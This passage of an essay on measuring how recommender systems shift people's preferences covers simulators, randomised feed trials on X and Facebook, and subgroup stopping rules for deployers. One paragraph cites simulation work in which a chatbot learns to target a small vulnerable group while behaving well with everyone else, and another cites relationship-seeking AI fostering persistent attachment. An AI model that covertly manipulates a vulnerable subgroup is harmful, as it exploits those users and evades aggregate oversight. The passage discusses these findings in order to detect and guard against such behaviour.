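No published study seems to have tested the whole 2022 method on real users, but several newer simulators address parts of it. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user three changing hidden states, to capture effects such as fatigue, mood and shifting preferences, and calibrates them against real interaction logs. The researchers defined these states themselves, so a good match with the logs is stronger evidence for the simulated behaviour than for the psychology assumed to cause it.

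Other simulators use language models to play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users received only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, their ratings of those genres tended to rise. The researchers present this as a reproduction of a known effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and say it needs testing on other data. A language model has probably read about that effect, so this result is weak evidence about how quickly a real viewer's taste would change.

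People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who manage the drift in their opinions by consuming less of what the platform recommends, which lets them return towards their earlier views. A simulator trained on records from before people began doing this would overestimate how far a recommender could shift their opinions.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses records from Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. Its model has separate parameters for which posts people see and whether they retweet them. Month by month, the model's results correlated well with the actual number of retweets per person (0.86) and how widely people spread their attention (0.85), but less well with how separate the audiences of different accounts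 were (0.61).

The researchers fitted the model to each month and checked it against the same month, so these figures show how well it describes the debate, not how well it forecasts. The model also treats posts by politicians and news outlets as fixed, although they would probably write differently for a different feed. In the simulations, a chronological feed made audiences less separate and modestly reduced engagement. The model predicts retweets and does not measure what people want or believe.

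### When the baseline is wrong

The penalty does not depend on whether a change is good. One person's feed might draw him into gambling while another's helps her quit. If each person picks ten items that score 0.9 under their new preferences and 0.5 under those they would have had with random recommendations, the distance is 4 for both, so the penalty discourages the recovery as much as the addiction. It would also discourage months of well-chosen lessons that lead someone to enjoy Spanish novels, because random videos would never have had that effect.

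Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless policies, just as ParetoUD rejects some helpful ones. However, their framework allows designers to define safe shifts in other ways. If someone has asked for help to stop gambling, the designer could use the preferences of people who have successfully stopped as the baseline. The designer would then judge which change is good by the person's request instead of by the random recommender.

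The measured effect of an algorithm also depends on the choice of starting point. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it.

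The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them afterwards. Three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed. A designer who tested only those people would have found no difference in opinion between the feeds and might have concluded that the algorithm did not influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues' second network tries to solve this problem by estimating people's original preferences, but their estimates of what would have happened under another recommender were somewhat less accurate than their ordinary predictions.

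### An order of work for a deployer

The deployer should first list the means of influence the system may use, in line with what people have consented to. The distance formula can't replace this list, because a recommender that hides one side of an argument could produce the same distance as one that presents both sides well. There is no good evidence that a written list prevents harm by itself, but testers can check the system's behaviour against it.

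The deployer should then estimate preference shifts separately for different groups. If 2% of users have a distance of 4 and everyone else has 0, the average is 0.08, which looks negligible. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that a chatbot can learn to target a group this small and behave well with nearly everyone else. The deployer can choose some groups in advance, such as teenagers or people who have set a spending limit. She should also look at the individuals with the largest estimated shifts, because the system may have learned to target a group that nobody thought to define. The evidence for this step comes only from simulations, and estimates for a small group will be poor if the records contain few of its members.

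Before anyone uses the system, the deployer needs a stopping rule that applies to each group as well as to the total. Suppose a trial puts 5,000 people on the new policy and 5,000 on the old one, and 2% of the people on each policy are vulnerable. Under the old policy, 10% of people overspend. The new policy raises this to 40% among vulnerable people and changes nothing for the rest.

| | Old policy | New policy | Difference | Standard error |
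|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 10.6% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Vulnerable people | 10% | 40% | 30 points | about 6 points |

A rule based on the total would very probably let the trial continue, while a rule for the vulnerable group would stop it. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) reports a similar result from simulated trials in which a treatment harmed only a minority. A standard test at the halfway point could stop the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was one standard deviation.

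Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm even if the policy harms nobody. The deployer could use a stricter threshold, or treat the first alarm as a reason to pause and collect more data. Switching the system off may not reverse the harm, since the people on X kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

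The next step is a limited randomised trial, which has the best evidence behind it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives meant to inform people or reduce hostility between parties. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which measuring time alone would not have shown.

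A trial should keep collecting data after the new policy ends, particularly if the recommender continues to learn. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from how people responded, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. If the trial and comparison groups share a recommender that learns from both, the new policy can also affect people who never received it.

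The deployer should ask people what they want before they use the system, while they use it, and well after. Stray and colleagues surveyed people when they joined, again before the election, and again before the inauguration, and put a question in their feeds each week. The comparison group should answer the same questions, because asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, as *Constructive Alignment* points out.

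Early measurements can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI systems improved users' mood at first, but this benefit shrank with repeated conversations. Users' psychological and social health did not improve, while their attachment to the systems persisted.

However, late surveys miss people who have dropped out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At that response rate, if 10% of those who replied said the system had harmed them, the true share among everyone who started could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. The deployer should therefore budget from the start for tracing people who leave.
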